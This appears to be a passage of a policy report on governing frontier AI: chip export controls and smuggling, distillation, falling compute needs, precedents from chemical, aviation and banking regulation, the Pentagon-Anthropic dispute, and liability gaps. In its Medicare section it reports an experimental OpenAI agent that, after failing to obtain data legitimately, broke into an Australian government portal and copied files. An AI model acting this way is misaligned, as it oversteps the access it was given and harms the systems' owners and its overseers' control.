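ChinaTalk doubts that Chinese companies can use these rented chips for large training runs, because of the delay in sending data over long distances. This is unconvincing, because the chips in a training run have to exchange data quickly with each other, and they can do that inside one building in Malaysia. It hardly matters if the engineers in Beijing wait a fraction of a second for a reply. Chinese limits on sending user data abroad are probably a bigger obstacle. If the November rule is enforceable, it could therefore reduce Chinese training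 capacity more than another tightening of the rules on shipments would.

American rules on finished chips cannot restrict the chips China makes itself. Huawei is the leading Chinese supplier, with about 600,000 of its Ascend 910B chips and 650,000 of the faster 910C. Together they equal about 700,000 H100s in computing power, or 3.5 per cent of the worldwide total, most of which comes from Nvidia. These figures may overstate what Huawei can produce alone, because in 2024 analysts found a processor made by TSMC in Taiwan inside an Ascend 910B. ChinaTalk reports that no outsider has properly tested whether Huawei's chips and software reach their stated speed.

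Huawei's small share is the best sign that the controls on chipmaking equipment and memory matter. Secretly obtaining and maintaining a factory's worth of lithography machines is much harder than hiding a crate of chips.

### How much smuggling there is

The most careful estimate of smuggling comes from *Diversion and resale* (2026) by Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks trends in AI. It estimates that smugglers had brought chips equivalent to about 660,000 H100s into China by the end of 2025, with a 90 per cent interval from 290,000 to 1.6 million. The central figure is about 3 per cent of the world's AI computing power and roughly what xAI had at the time. The estimate excludes remote access.

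Epoch AI's final figure combines two estimates. For the first, on the export side, it collected indictments and press investigations, discounted them for allegations that might be false or exaggerated, and scaled the result up to account for undetected cases. This gave a median of 530,000. For the second, on the Chinese side, it multiplied the likely number of grey-market sellers by how much each one probably sold, and got 700,000.

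The export-side figure depends heavily on two unsettled cases. Allegations against employees of the server maker Supermicro account for about 141,000 H100-equivalents, and chips missing from the Singaporean cloud company Megaspeed for another 111,000, out of a database total of about 282,000. The Megaspeed figure comes from the gap between the 136,000 chips the company imported and the 86,000 that Nvidia found at its sites. Epoch AI's model allows for the possibility that none of the missing chips went to China.

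The larger uncertainty is how much smuggling goes undetected. Epoch AI assumes that investigators have found about a quarter of it, partly by analogy with tax evasion and corporate fraud. A detection rate of 10 per cent would imply a total eight times as large as a rate of 80 per cent would. ChinaTalk's lower estimate is well within Epoch AI's range, but both draw on the same 2024 study by the Center for a New American Security, so they don't confirm each other as strongly as independent estimates would.

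The number of these chips in one place matters as much as the total. A cluster of 100,000 H100s running at half its top speed would need about 23 days to perform 10²⁶ operations. A single company could therefore train a very large model with less than a sixth of the smuggled chips if it had that many in one data centre. Reporters who investigated the trade in 2024 mostly found small deals. They identified between 70 and 100 sellers, many of them handling dozens or hundreds of chips at a time. The Supermicro case suggests that much larger operations followed in 2025.

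C4ADS (2026), a Washington non-profit that investigates illicit networks, searched Chinese government records and Southeast Asian trade data for individual transactions. It found that Chinese universities and research institutes had bought at least 56 restricted Nvidia chips in about six months, for $1.7 million. It also identified 50 shipments, worth about $13.4 million, that reached Hong Kong and mainland China through other Asian countries between 2023 and 2025.

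These sums are far smaller than the billions of dollars in Epoch AI's cases, and 56 chips are too few to train a frontier model. But most of the institutions had ties to the Chinese government and the defence industry, and BIS said when it imposed the original controls that even small quantities of advanced chips could help a military. The controls can thus fail to keep chips from weapons researchers, which was their first purpose, while doing better at limiting the very large clusters that frontier developers want.

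### Distillation and open-weight models

A developer can also use distillation to benefit from expensive training that another company has already paid for, without access to that company's chips. The developer sends the company's stronger model a large number of questions, keeps the good answers, and trains its own model to produce similar ones.

In January 2025, DeepSeek measured the benefit of distillation by training smaller open-weight models from Alibaba and Meta on about 800,000 examples, most of them written by its R1 model. One of Alibaba's models, with 32 billion parameters, then solved 72.6 per cent of the problems in a difficult American mathematics contest. When DeepSeek instead put the same model through large-scale reinforcement learning without R1's answers, which took far more computing power, the model solved 47 per cent.

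OpenAI said at the time that it had evidence of DeepSeek using OpenAI's models in this way. Chip controls can't prevent distillation, because the student's developer needs only an account with the company that runs the stronger model. That company can ban suspicious accounts, limit how much each customer uses and hide the model's reasoning, but it also wants to sell access to as many people as possible. Distillation works best for catching up, because a developer that depends on a rival's answers will usually stay somewhat behind that rival.

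Anyone who downloads an open-weight model skips training and needs only a few chips to run it. DeepSeek-R1 fits on one server with eight H200s. That server has a TPP of about 127,000, or 1 per cent of what Chinese companies can rent from one data centre before the November rule requires a licence.

Chinese companies publish most of the best open-weight models, so American controls on exports to China do little to limit who has access to advanced AI elsewhere. A country that does not qualify for American chips can download a Chinese model and run it on older hardware. This weakens any scheme that makes access to chips conditional on following safety rules. Such a country would still find it hard to train a frontier model or to serve tens of millions of users.

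### Falling compute needs

Better training methods reduce the computing power needed to reach a given level of ability. Suppose the amount falls by a factor of six each year, which is close to recent estimates. In two years, a model that takes 10²⁶ operations to train today would take one thirty-sixth as many, or about 3 × 10²⁴. The last column shows how long that training would take on 760 H100s running at half their top speed. A data centre abroad can rent at most that many H100s to Chinese companies without coming under the November rule.

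| Years from now | Operations needed for the same ability | Time on 760 H100s |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10²⁶ | 8.4 years |
| 1 | 1.7 × 10²⁵ | 17 months |
| 2 | 2.8 × 10²⁴ | 12 weeks |
| 3 | 4.6 × 10²³ | 2 weeks |

A limit that rules out training such a model today would hardly slow its training in three years. By then, companies with far more chips would have used the same methods to build something better. So a fixed limit on chips can preserve a lead for a long time, but it can't keep a particular dangerous ability out of reach for long.

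The example also exaggerates what a small developer could do. Many improvements help large training runs more than small ones, as Davidson points out in *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?* (2026). In Davidson's hypothetical case, a new model design makes training 4 times as efficient at 10²⁵ operations but only 1.1 times as efficient at 10²⁰. A developer with few chips would therefore not get the full sixfold gain each year.

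Anthropic's recent disclosures suggest that training frontier models already takes less compute than most outsiders assumed. Radar Digital's *Anthropic compares Claude training with OpenAI's* (2026) reports that, according to Anthropic's chief science officer, Jared Kaplan, most of the Claude models the company released in 2026 took less than 10²⁶ operations to train. The AI Diffusion Rule's control on model weights began at 10²⁶ operations, so it would not have covered most of these models had it stayed in force unchanged.

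Developers now gain a great deal from reinforcement learning, the stage of training that follows pretraining. Kaplan (2026) explains in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* that pretraining teaches a model to predict text, while reinforcement learning teaches it to solve problems and write code. IT之家, a Chinese technology site, reports figures from the article in *Anthropic 回应 OpenAI“AI 限速”倡议* (2026). OpenAI's GPT-4o and o3 were almost equally good at predicting text, but o3 scored 149 on Anthropic's version of a general capability index and GPT-4o scored 127. GPT-4.5 predicted text better than either but scored 137. A limit based on pretraining alone would have stopped GPT-4.5 before the more capable o3.

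Anthropic called a threshold of 10²⁶ operations a starting point when it supported a California law on frontier AI. Sam McCandlish, a co-founder of the company, said in December that relying on that figure alone had left the Hugging Face break-in outside regulation, and that Anthropic had recommended 10²⁵ since June, according to IT之家's *Anthropic 称今年多数 Claude 模型训练算力低于 10²⁶ FLOPs*. But if efficiency improves sixfold a year, models of the same ability would fall below the lower threshold after only about 15 months.

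This is also a problem for a treaty that relies on counting chips. *backslashN's Shortform* (2026), a discussion on the forum LessWrong, calls the disclosure bad news for agreements that depend on verifying compute, since a secret project would need less of it. Vladimir Nesov replied there that "most" models leaves room for the largest Claude models to have used more than 10²⁶, and that the important threshold is the computing power that dangerous abilities require. Nesov is right on both points, but nobody knows that threshold in advance, and it falls as methods improve. MIRI's draft treaty accounts for this by restricting research on training methods as well as training itself, but export controls on chips have no comparable provision.

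Computing power still matters for finding better methods, because researchers have to test their ideas. *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration* (Tadepalli, 2026) uses a simple model in which progress depends on research labour to the power of 0.55 multiplied by research compute to the power of 0.45. In that model, a company with as much labour as its rival but a tenth of the chips for experiments would progress at 0.1⁰·⁴⁵, or about 35 per cent, of the rival's speed. This is a good argument for using chip controls to stay ahead, as long as the leader's methods do not leak. If researchers publish them or take them to another employer, companies that are behind can skip most of the experiments.

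### How far behind Chinese models are

The gap between American and Chinese models is best measured in time, because a difference of a few points on a test can mean a great deal or very little. On the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines the results of many tests into one score, Chinese models reached the level of the best American ones about seven months later on average from 2023 to the end of 2025, with the lag varying between 4 and 14 months. In late 2026 the best Chinese models are still some months behind.

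Seven months is a small lag for an industry with about a seventh of the world's computing power. Efficiency gains help to explain it. If the compute needed to reach a given capability falls sixfold in a year, it falls by a factor of about 2.8 in seven months, so a developer with the latest methods and a little over a third of the leader's training compute could match what the leader had seven months earlier. Distillation may narrow the gap further, in which case the index overstates what Chinese companies could do without American models to learn from. The index also covers only models that outsiders can test, and American companies have trained stronger ones that they have not released.

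### Whether controls slow a rival

The controls evidently cause some difficulty for Chinese companies. Epoch AI reports that smuggled chips can sell for one and a half to two times the manufacturer's price, which buyers wouldn't pay if they could easily get equivalent chips legally. Chinese companies also have a large share of their computing power in foreign data centres, which makes it vulnerable to rules like the November one.

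It is hard to say how far behind Chinese companies would be without the controls. American companies already led before October 2022, while China could still buy the same chips, and they have had more money to spend on data centres since. The measured gap is a matter of months, and the controls are only one of its causes. The controls have therefore probably not delayed China's best models by years, unless China would otherwise have overtaken the United States.

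Chip controls may have a larger effect on how widely Chinese companies can use AI. With seven times as many chips, companies can run many more copies of a model, serve more customers and do more research. This matters more as AI systems take over work that people used to do, because a country short of chips can then get less of that work done.

Export controls can also help Chinese chipmakers. When the United States allowed sales of Nvidia's H20 chip to China again in 2025, China restricted imports of it, which gave Huawei and other Chinese chipmakers customers who might have preferred Nvidia. Controls on chipmaking machines limit how quickly those companies can benefit, but alternating between bans and sales lets China obtain American chips while encouraging it to replace them.

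### Whether controls make any developer safer

The American chip rules are mostly meant to slow a rival, which is a different aim from making AI safer. A company that cannot buy chips does not have to test its models better, and it may even test them less if it is trying to catch up. The leading American developers keep their chips whether or not they are careful.

BIS also defended the Diffusion Rule on safety grounds. It argued that spreading advanced models in stages would give people time to understand the risks of each generation and develop safeguards before the most advanced weights and largest clusters reached the whole world. The argument is reasonable, but the benefit depends on how that time is used. If the leading companies use their lead to build the next model faster, models will become more powerful while safeguards stay the same. The US government has ruled out compulsory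 licences for frontier models, so nothing in American law requires these companies to use their lead to improve safety.

A stronger case for controls is that they keep the number of frontier developers small. Two governments could in principle regulate a dozen companies, but nobody could inspect thousands. If every large company and many criminal groups could train a frontier model, rules for OpenAI and Alibaba would protect people much less. This advantage is temporary, because compute needs are falling and some developers release their model weights openly, but it could last while states try to reach an agreement.

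The November rule could contribute more directly, because it makes suppliers and data centres find out who uses large amounts of computing power, which a safety regulator would also need to know. BIS will also review licence applications for the affected data centres case by case, so it could ask whether a customer tests its models for dangerous abilities before releasing them. At present it reviews applications to find out whether the chips will serve a Chinese company, and an American developer that rents the same data centre does not have to answer any safety questions.

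## How international rules have reached private companies in other industries

Like export controls, other rules made by states also reach private companies. International inspectors visit private chemical plants, airlines lose routes when their home regulator fails an international audit, and banks question customers because of standards that are not in any treaty. The important question for AI is why national governments imposed these rules on companies and enforced them.

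### Inspectors in chemical plants

The Chemical Weapons Convention has 193 parties, and its inspectors work for the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW) in The Hague. Britain applies the treaty to companies through a 1996 law. Anyone who works with certain toxic chemicals must give the government information and let OPCW inspectors in, according to the Department for Energy Security and Net Zero's *Annual Report for 2025 on the Operation of the Chemical Weapons Act* (2026). Officials collect data from about 350 organisations a year and send declarations to the OPCW, which chooses sites to check. OPCW inspectors made five visits in Britain in 2025, three of them to industrial plants, and left no issues unresolved.

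Chemical plants get little warning of inspections under the Chemical Weapons Convention. India's National Authority for the convention may receive only 24 hours' notice for a site that handles the most dangerous chemicals, and 120 hours' notice for the least tightly controlled plants. India had undergone 393 inspections by November 2024.

The OPCW carried out 200 industrial inspections worldwide in 2024, averaging 11 inspector-days each (OPCW, 2025). It cut the number during the pandemic and plans to return to 241 a year in 2027. By the early 2010s, governments had declared about 5,400 industrial sites. At 241 visits a year, inspectors would reach the average site once every 22 years, though they visit riskier plants more often. Inspections this infrequent may be enough to deter a chemical company, but they would not work for AI, because a large data centre could break the limits in MIRI's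 draft treaty within hours.

Governments comply less consistently than British companies do. The OPCW (2025) reports that 83 states had declared relevant activities for the previous year by the end of May 2025, and that 69 of them had sent at least part of the declaration on time. According to the OPCW's *Opening Statement by the Director-General to the Thirtieth Session* (2025), 131 states have comprehensive laws to carry out the treaty, while 62 have partial laws or none. A company in one of those 62 countries may face no penalty for ignoring a rule that its government has accepted.

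The treaty's worst failures involve governments. Syria joined in 2013 and hid important parts of its weapons programme. OPCW inspectors had long said that its declaration was incomplete, but they could confirm the deception only after the Assad government fell in December 2024. The OPCW also cannot investigate a reported use of chemical weapons unless a member state asks it to. In the Department for Energy Security and Net Zero's *Statement to the 31st Session of the Conference of the States Parties*, Britain accused Russia of using toxic chemicals in Ukraine and called it the gravest threat to the convention. The treaty has had less trouble with private companies, but an AI developer with its government's full support would be as hard to inspect as a state programme.

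The chemical industry had commercial reasons to cooperate. Since 2000, the Chemical Weapons Convention has barred its parties from trading many of the chemicals it lists with countries outside the treaty. The industry's main American trade association warned in 1997 that its members could lose up to $600 million a year in exports if the Senate refused to ratify the treaty, and it lobbied for ratification.

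### Airlines and the power to refuse flights

The International Civil Aviation Organization (ICAO), a UN agency, sets safety standards under a treaty that states signed in Chicago in 1944. It also has 193 members. A standard reaches an airline in these steps:

1. ICAO's governing council adopts the standard by a two-thirds vote. It takes effect unless a majority of member states object.
2. Each state writes the standard into its own law or tells ICAO how its rules differ.
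3. The national regulator certifies airlines, aircraft and pilots, and can ground them.
4. ICAO audits the regulator and publishes the results.
5. Other states must recognise certificates that meet the standards, but they can turn away airlines whose certificates do not.

The first step deals with one of the problems of state consent. States agreed in the original treaty that silence would count as acceptance, so ICAO can update technical rules without waiting for 193 ratifications. But any state can opt out of a standard by declaring that its own rules differ.

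The International Civil Aviation Organization (ICAO) made its safety audits of countries mandatory in 1999. Auditors ask whether a country has adequate laws, enough qualified inspectors and a working system for fixing safety problems. In recent years the average country has met about 70 per cent of the requirements. ICAO does not fine countries for low scores, but an audit can seriously harm a country when other governments act on it.

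In 2015 ICAO announced a significant safety concern about Thailand's aviation regulator, which had certified airlines without checking them properly. Japan and South Korea stopped Thai airlines from adding flights. NokScoot, a new private airline, had to delay its planned service to Japan. The United States lowered Thailand's safety rating later that year, which barred Thai airlines from starting American routes. Thailand created a new regulator and recertified its international airlines, and ICAO withdrew its warning in 2017. The airlines had lost business because of their government's failure, so they had a strong reason to want a better regulator.

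The EU publishes its own list of banned airlines. In June 2025, 169 airlines were on it, including 142 banned because regulators in 17 countries supervised airlines badly.

These examples mostly involve countries with less power than the ones judging them, but in the case of the Boeing 737 MAX, other countries had to judge the United States. The American regulator had certified the aircraft after leaving much of the work to Boeing's own employees, and other countries had largely relied on its judgement. Two crashes killed 346 people. China grounded the aircraft on 11 March 2019, the day after the second crash, followed by the EU on 12 March and the United States on 13 March. Mutual recognition had spread one regulator's mistake around the world, and certification of states for AI could do the same. But foreign governments were still able to ground an American aircraft before the United States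 did.

### Public lists that raise a country's banking costs

The G7 created the Financial Action Task Force (FATF) in 1989, without a treaty, to fight money laundering. It has grown from 16 members to 40, and more than 200 countries and territories have promised to follow its 40 recommendations. One requires banks to identify their customers, and another requires them to report suspicious transactions. Governments put the recommendations into law and punish banks that break those laws. In October 2024, for example, TD Bank pleaded guilty in the United States and agreed to pay about $3 billion over failures in its anti-money-laundering controls.

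The FATF and its regional partners send experts from other countries to review each member's laws and how well they work. A country with serious weaknesses goes on a public "grey list" while it fixes them. Foreign banks then tend to ask more questions about payments to and from that country, charge more for them or stop handling them. In a 2021 International Monetary Fund working paper, Mizuho Kida and Simon Paetzold estimated that grey-listing reduces the money flowing into a country by 7.6 per cent of its GDP on average. The effect is hard to isolate because countries on the list often have other economic problems. The FATF calls on all countries to take stronger precautions with the worst cases, currently Iran, North Korea and Myanmar.

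In 2022 the FATF found that countries complied satisfactorily with 76 per cent of its recommendations on paper, up from 36 per cent in 2012. But of the 120 countries it had assessed, 97 per cent had only low or moderate success in getting banks and other businesses to prevent money laundering. Governments facing a public list pass laws quickly but often enforce them badly. An international body that certified states for AI would therefore have to examine how national regulators treat developers in practice, which takes far more time and expertise than reading statutes.

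The lists also put less pressure on the strongest economies. In 2016 the FATF gave the United States its lowest rating on identifying the real owners of American companies, but it never put the country on the grey list. Congress later passed a law requiring companies to report their owners, but in March 2025 the Treasury exempted domestic companies from it.

### Resolution 1540 and the Khan network

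Abdul Qadeer Khan, who helped build Pakistan's nuclear bomb, ran a network that bought parts from private workshops in several countries and sold nuclear technology to Iran, Libya and North Korea. In October 2003 officials stopped a ship taking parts for uranium-enrichment centrifuges to Libya. A Malaysian company, Scomi Precision Engineering, had made them. The company said it had not known what the parts were for, and Malaysian police cleared it of wrongdoing. Malaysia had no comprehensive law controlling such exports.

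In April 2004, the UN Security Council adopted Resolution 1540, which requires every state to prohibit private actors from making, acquiring or trafficking in nuclear, chemical and biological weapons. States must also control related materials and technology, including their export. Because the Council used its binding powers under the UN Charter, countries that had no part in the negotiations had to change their laws without ratifying anything. Some governments complained that the Council was acting as a world legislature.

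By 2022 about 185 of the UN's 193 members had sent the Council at least one report on their measures. The committee that receives the reports cannot punish states, and mostly tries to arrange help for governments that lack laws or trained staff. The OPCW's *Annual UNSG Report on Measures to Prevent Terrorists from Acquiring Weapons* (2026) describes workshops on chemical security laws and border controls in Africa, Asia and elsewhere. Malaysia took six years to pass its Strategic Trade Act, which required companies to get permits to export sensitive goods. In July 2025 Malaysia began using the law to require permits for exports of American AI chips.

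Resolution 1540 is the closest the UN has come to regulating private conduct worldwide, but it suited all five permanent members of the Security Council because it restricted smugglers and terrorists without limiting the members' own arsenals. Before the vote, China also got the drafters to remove a reference to intercepting suspicious cargo. A similar resolution on frontier AI would restrict leading companies in the United States and China, and either government could veto it.

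The UN Security Council could more easily agree on stopping terrorists from using AI to make weapons. Resolution 1540 may already cover part of this, because its definition of "related materials" includes technology that is on a national control list and could be used to design a biological weapon. A government that put a dangerous model on its list could arguably have a duty under the resolution to control it, though the United States no longer lists model weights.

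### What the successes have in common

All these systems controlled something definite, applied to companies that wanted access to foreign markets or suppliers, carried a penalty that other countries could impose, and had support from powerful states. Frontier AI meets some of these conditions.

| Condition | Chemical plants | Airlines | Banks | Frontier AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Something to count or license | Listed chemicals and the plants that make them | Aircraft, pilots and airlines | Banks and their customers | Chips; no US licence for training |
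| Access that companies want | Trade with treaty parties | Foreign airports | Payments through foreign banks | Foreign customers and, for most developers, American chips |
| Penalty from other countries | Trade bans | Refusal of flights | Slower and costlier payments | Chip controls and market bans, but no common standard |
| Powerful states in favour | United States and Russia | United States and its wartime allies | G7 | EU in favour; United States opposed |

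Regulators can count chips, but running a published AI model takes few of them, while making tonnes of nerve agent from a published formula still requires buying the ingredients. Licensing companies may therefore be a better approach than counting objects. Aviation regulators examine how an airline trains its pilots and investigates faults, and an AI regulator could examine how a developer tests its models and protects their weights.

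*Learning from the past for designing AI global governance systems* (Greenspon, 2020) compares earlier international arrangements by how hard it is to enter the regulated activity and how easily companies can go elsewhere. Greenspon thought AI had relatively low barriers to entry. That is still true of using and adapting models but not of training the best ones, so international rules are more likely to cover the companies that build frontier models than everyone who modifies those models later.

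Frontier developers also want foreign customers, because they need large revenues to pay for data centres. A ban from the EU market would cost most of them more than a safety test would. The incentive to comply is weaker for a developer that publishes its weights or sells mainly at home, as many Chinese developers do.

Foreign governments could penalize even an American AI company, as they did Boeing, but they lack an agreed finding to act on. Japan and South Korea could restrict Thai airlines in 2015 without investigating Thailand's regulator themselves, because ICAO had already done so. No international body audits how countries supervise AI developers, so a government that bans a foreign model has to justify the decision and face any retaliation alone. A shared audit could be useful even before states agree on penalties. Trager and colleagues suggest that a small group of states could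 start such a regime and admit others later, which is how the FATF grew.

Industry would have a large role in writing the standards. Microsoft's *Global Governance* (2024), which draws on case studies of ICAO, the FATF and other bodies, recommends that national rules and international governance both build on industry standards, and that international governance complement national rules. Aviation and chemical regulators already rely on engineers from industry. But the rules would cover Microsoft itself, and the 737 MAX crashes showed the danger of a regulator depending too heavily on the manufacturer's own staff.

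The failure to add inspections to the biological weapons treaty shows how much the support of a powerful state matters. The treaty, which dates from 1972, has no inspectors. States spent more than six years negotiating a protocol that would have allowed visits to laboratories and factories, but the United States rejected the draft in July 2001. It argued that visits would expose commercial and defence secrets without reliably detecting violations, since legitimate laboratories use much of the same equipment as weapons programmes. An American government could make the same argument against inspecting AI companies. Biotechnology companies also wanted access to foreign markets, but that was not enough to get the protocol adopted once the United States opposed it.

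### The Pentagon and Anthropic

In every successful case, a national government had to be willing and able to enforce the rule on its own companies. Some people doubt that governments can still do this with the largest AI developers. A 2026 dispute between the Pentagon and Anthropic provides evidence about the American government's power.

Anthropic had a Pentagon contract worth up to $200 million, according to Mondaq's *Federal Court Rules Government’s Anthropic Supply Chain Designation Was Unlawful Retaliation* (2026). The Pentagon wanted to use Anthropic's Claude models for any lawful purpose, but the company refused to allow their use for mass surveillance of Americans or for fully autonomous weapons. On 27 February President Trump ordered all federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's products, and Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth declared the company a supply chain risk, a label the government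 had previously used only for foreign adversaries. Military contractors had to cut their commercial ties with Anthropic.

Days earlier, Hegseth had proposed using the Defense Production Act to force the company to supply its technology, according to MeriTalk's *Federal Judge Rules DOD Anthropic Supply Risk Designation Is Illegal*. This 1950 law lets the president direct private companies to meet national defence needs. President Biden issued an order under it in 2023 that made developers report their largest training runs and safety test results, but Trump revoked the order in January 2025. The American government therefore already has a law it can use to demand information from frontier developers, although a court might limit its use.

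Two courts reached different results on the blacklisting because the Pentagon had used two laws. On 27 August Judge Rita Lin in California permanently blocked the designation under the first law. She found that the government had punished Anthropic for criticising it and had given the company no fair chance to respond. On 25 September a federal appeals court in Washington voted two to one to uphold the Pentagon's decision under the second law, the Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act of 2018.

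The appeals court did not dispute Lin's conclusions. According to Steptoe's *D.C. Circuit Clarifies Scope Of Department Of War’s Exclusion Authority Under FASCSA* (2026), it held that the 2018 law requires only a reasonable finding of risk, not evidence of hostile intent. The judges thought the Pentagon could reasonably fear that Claude would refuse to cooperate during a military operation. The dissenting judge believed the law also required malicious intent. ETV Bharat's *US Federal Court Says Pentagon Can Label Anthropic A Supply Chain Risk* (2026) explains that the Pentagon can keep removing Claude from its systems and stop contractors from using it in defence work. The ruling does not bar Anthropic from the rest of the government.

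Anthropic asked the full appeals court to reconsider on 13 October, and the government opposed the request on 18 November. In *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?*, Morse (2026) expects the court to rehear the case because it has reversed three major pro-executive rulings since 2018. The court had not announced a decision on the request by early December.

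The dispute is stronger evidence that the government can punish a developer than that it can make one obey. Anthropic lost military business but kept its two restrictions. It could do this because it had other customers and the government still wanted its technology. Lin noted that officials were discussing a possible collaboration on Anthropic's Mythos model while calling the company a risk. A law requiring safety tests before any sale in the United States would be much harder to resist, because a company that didn't comply would lose its whole home market. Such a law would also have a firmer legal basis than an order aimed at one critic. The Pentagon, however, was using its power to remove a developer's limits on military use of its models.

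## What goes unregulated when companies build frontier AI

Nobody has written rules for some of what frontier AI developers now do. In June 2026 an OpenAI agent, an AI system that carries out tasks on its own with tools such as a web browser, broke into an Australian government website. OpenAI told Australia in September. No law clearly required the company to report the breach, and most AI laws did not cover the model because OpenAI had never released it.

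### The Medicare breach

OpenAI was training and evaluating an experimental model that lacked the full safeguards of its public products, according to IT-Online's *OpenAI promises to do better after Australian breaches* (2026). The company had asked the model to do routine research on government spending on medicines for skin conditions, for which it was supposed to use published statistics. After failing to get non-public data from another Australian agency, the model broke into the statistics portal of Medicare, the country's public health insurance system, early on 19 June, Australian time.

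Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) uses emails and text messages tabled in parliament to reconstruct what followed. OpenAI's security team had recorded the breach by 12 August, after a review of billions of training and evaluation runs. On 10 September, 83 days after the breach, it emailed a public tip address at Services Australia, the agency that runs the portal. Staff noticed the email a day and a half later, and the news took nine days to reach the prime minister's office.

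The agent copied internal files and aggregate statistics, but OpenAI found no evidence that the agent had seen anyone's medical records. Prime Minister Anthony Albanese called the direct effects minor. But Australia's systems had not detected the intrusion, and he said investigators would look into why (Cyprus Mail, *OpenAI agent hacks Australian government health portal*, 2026). OpenAI also found that its models had been active on three other Australian government websites.

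The victim of a cyberattack usually has to work out who did it first. In this case the company admitted it, but Australia still had no obvious legal claim.

### When a state answers for a company

The International Law Commission, a UN body of legal experts, set out the general rules in its 2001 Articles on State Responsibility. The articles are not a treaty, but international courts treat many of them as customary law. A state is responsible for conduct that breaches one of its international obligations if the conduct is attributable to it, meaning the law treats the conduct as the state's own.

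A private company's conduct is not normally attributable to any state. It is attributable if the company is exercising governmental powers granted by law, as a private prison operator does, or if it acts on a government's instructions or under its direction or control. A government can also adopt a company's act as its own afterwards.

The test for control is strict. In 1986 the International Court of Justice (ICJ) found that the United States had financed, trained and equipped the Contra rebels in Nicaragua, but that this did not make it responsible for all their abuses. For that, the United States would have needed effective control of the operations in which the abuses were committed. By that standard, a Pentagon contract or a government stake in OpenAI would not make the United States responsible for the company's acts. An order from US intelligence to break into the portal would have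 made it responsible for the break-in, but there is no sign of one.

States also have a duty of due diligence, which makes them responsible for their own failure to prevent harm. In 1946 two British warships hit mines in Albanian waters. The ICJ never established who had laid the mines, but it held Albania responsible because Albania must have known about them and gave no warning. In an earlier case, fumes from a private company's smelter in British Columbia had damaged farmland and forests across the border in Washington state. A tribunal ordered Canada to pay compensation and to make sure the smelter limited its fumes.

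Due diligence is a duty to take reasonable steps, so a state can meet it and still fail to prevent the harm. Australia would have to show that the US government knew or should have known what OpenAI's agent was doing, and could have stopped it. That would be very hard to show for the June incident, since OpenAI itself did not notice until August. If another agent does the same next year, the US government will find it harder to claim it did not know. Governments also disagree about whether the duty binds them in cyberspace. A UN expert group included a version of it in its 2015 report, but only as a voluntary norm.

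Even a strong claim might never reach a judge. The International Court of Justice can hear a case only if both states accept its jurisdiction, and the United States withdrew its general acceptance in 1985.

| Possible claim | What the claimant must show | Main difficulty |
|---|---|---|
| Australia against the United States, for the breach itself | OpenAI acted for the US government, or the government adopted the act | No evidence of either |
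| Australia against the United States, for lack of due diligence | Washington knew or should have known, and did too little | OpenAI itself did not know at the time |
| Australian prosecutors against OpenAI | The company had the required intention or knowledge | Nobody at OpenAI told the agent to break in |
| The Australian government against OpenAI, for damages | The company was careless and caused a loss | Little measurable loss |
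| Patients against OpenAI | The agent took their data | No evidence that it did |

Several Australian experts called for a criminal case against the company. Blaine Hattie, a lawyer quoted in Information Age's *Experts say OpenAI should be charged for Medicare attack*, said this would be difficult because the offence of unauthorised access requires intention or knowledge. An AI agent has no legal personality and cannot have either, so prosecutors would have to prove that the company intended or knew about something the agent did without instructions. In November the federal police said that they had received no formal report of a crime and had not opened an investigation.

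Australia now plans to change the law. Its agencies recommended considering a "failure to prevent" offence, according to Information Age's *Australia plots AI crackdown after OpenAI's Medicare breach*. A company would commit this offence if its model caused harm that the company had not taken reasonable steps to prevent. The offence would apply due diligence to companies instead of states, and it would avoid the question of what the agent intended. Prosecutors could ask why an experimental model without full safeguards had access to the internet.

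An Australian conviction would matter only if Australia could enforce it itself, because courts generally do not collect another country's criminal fines. Australia has some leverage, because OpenAI and Anthropic have each agreed to be the main customer of large data centres awaiting official clearance there.

### Nobody had to report it

OpenAI and Anthropic told an Australian parliamentary inquiry in October that they could choose whether to notify the authorities about such breaches, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI, Anthropic tell Australia they would welcome data breach rules*. Both said they would support a legal duty to do so. Jason Kwon, OpenAI's chief strategy officer, said the company had been trying to develop its own standard as it learned about the breaches, and that a law would be a better way to set one.

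Australia requires firms to disclose an intrusion within 72 hours, according to TimesLIVE's *Australia steps up response to AI* (2026), but the government was still considering a similar duty for AI companies whose own products carry out the intrusion. Under a 72-hour limit counted from 12 August, the government would have learned of the intrusion about 26 days earlier. The limit would not have shortened the eight weeks before OpenAI noticed, so a reporting duty also needs rules on how closely developers must monitor their agents.

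The United States imposes no general duty to report dangerous AI behaviour either. California's law on frontier AI requires developers to report some critical incidents to state officials, normally within 15 days. But a loss of control over a model counts only if it kills or injures someone, and the law would not have required anyone to tell Australia. The hotline that the United States and China agreed on in September would not have helped a third country.

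On 10 November the Australian government said it would make immediate reporting mandatory, according to CNA's *Australia tightens AI oversight rules after OpenAI agent breached government website*. A new regulator would be able to penalise companies that report late or refuse independent checks of their models. The bill will not reach parliament until 2027. If it passes, it will do more to fill this gap than any international body does, but only for Australia. OpenAI has notified dozens of affected organisations about its agents' behaviour, and many other governments still depend on the company to tell them voluntarily.

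### Models that never leave the company

Most rules on technology, including export controls and product laws, apply when something is transferred to someone else. They may not apply when a developer's staff use a model on the developer's own servers.

The chemical weapons treaty, by contrast, requires a factory that makes enough of a listed chemical to declare it even if it never sells any, because the danger begins with production. AI can also do harm without being sold, and the model that broke into the Medicare portal was for internal use only.

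Developers rely heavily on unreleased models. METR, a Californian non-profit that evaluates AI systems, studied Anthropic's research between August and October 2026. It found three such models in use, whose training had ended between July and October, according to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* In informal polls, to which METR gave little weight, staff who used the most capable model said on average that it made them about 12 times as productive. Axios reported on 24 November that many employees at Anthropic and OpenAI no longer believed their companies' strongest internal models could be released safely. Some staff were debating whether to keep future models for internal use only.

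That might protect the public from misuse by customers. It would also take the most capable models out of reach of most of the existing rules:

- The United States removed model weights from its export control list in November 2026, and internal use at an American site would seldom have needed a licence anyway.
- The voluntary American testing scheme gives officials access to a model in the weeks before its release, so a company that plans no release has little occasion to offer the model.
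- The Council of Europe's convention exempts most research on systems that are not yet available for use.
- The EU AI Act exempts research before a model goes on the EU market. Its preamble adds that models with systemic risk should always be subject to the relevant duties, so lawyers could argue either way about a powerful model that a developer uses for years and never sells.

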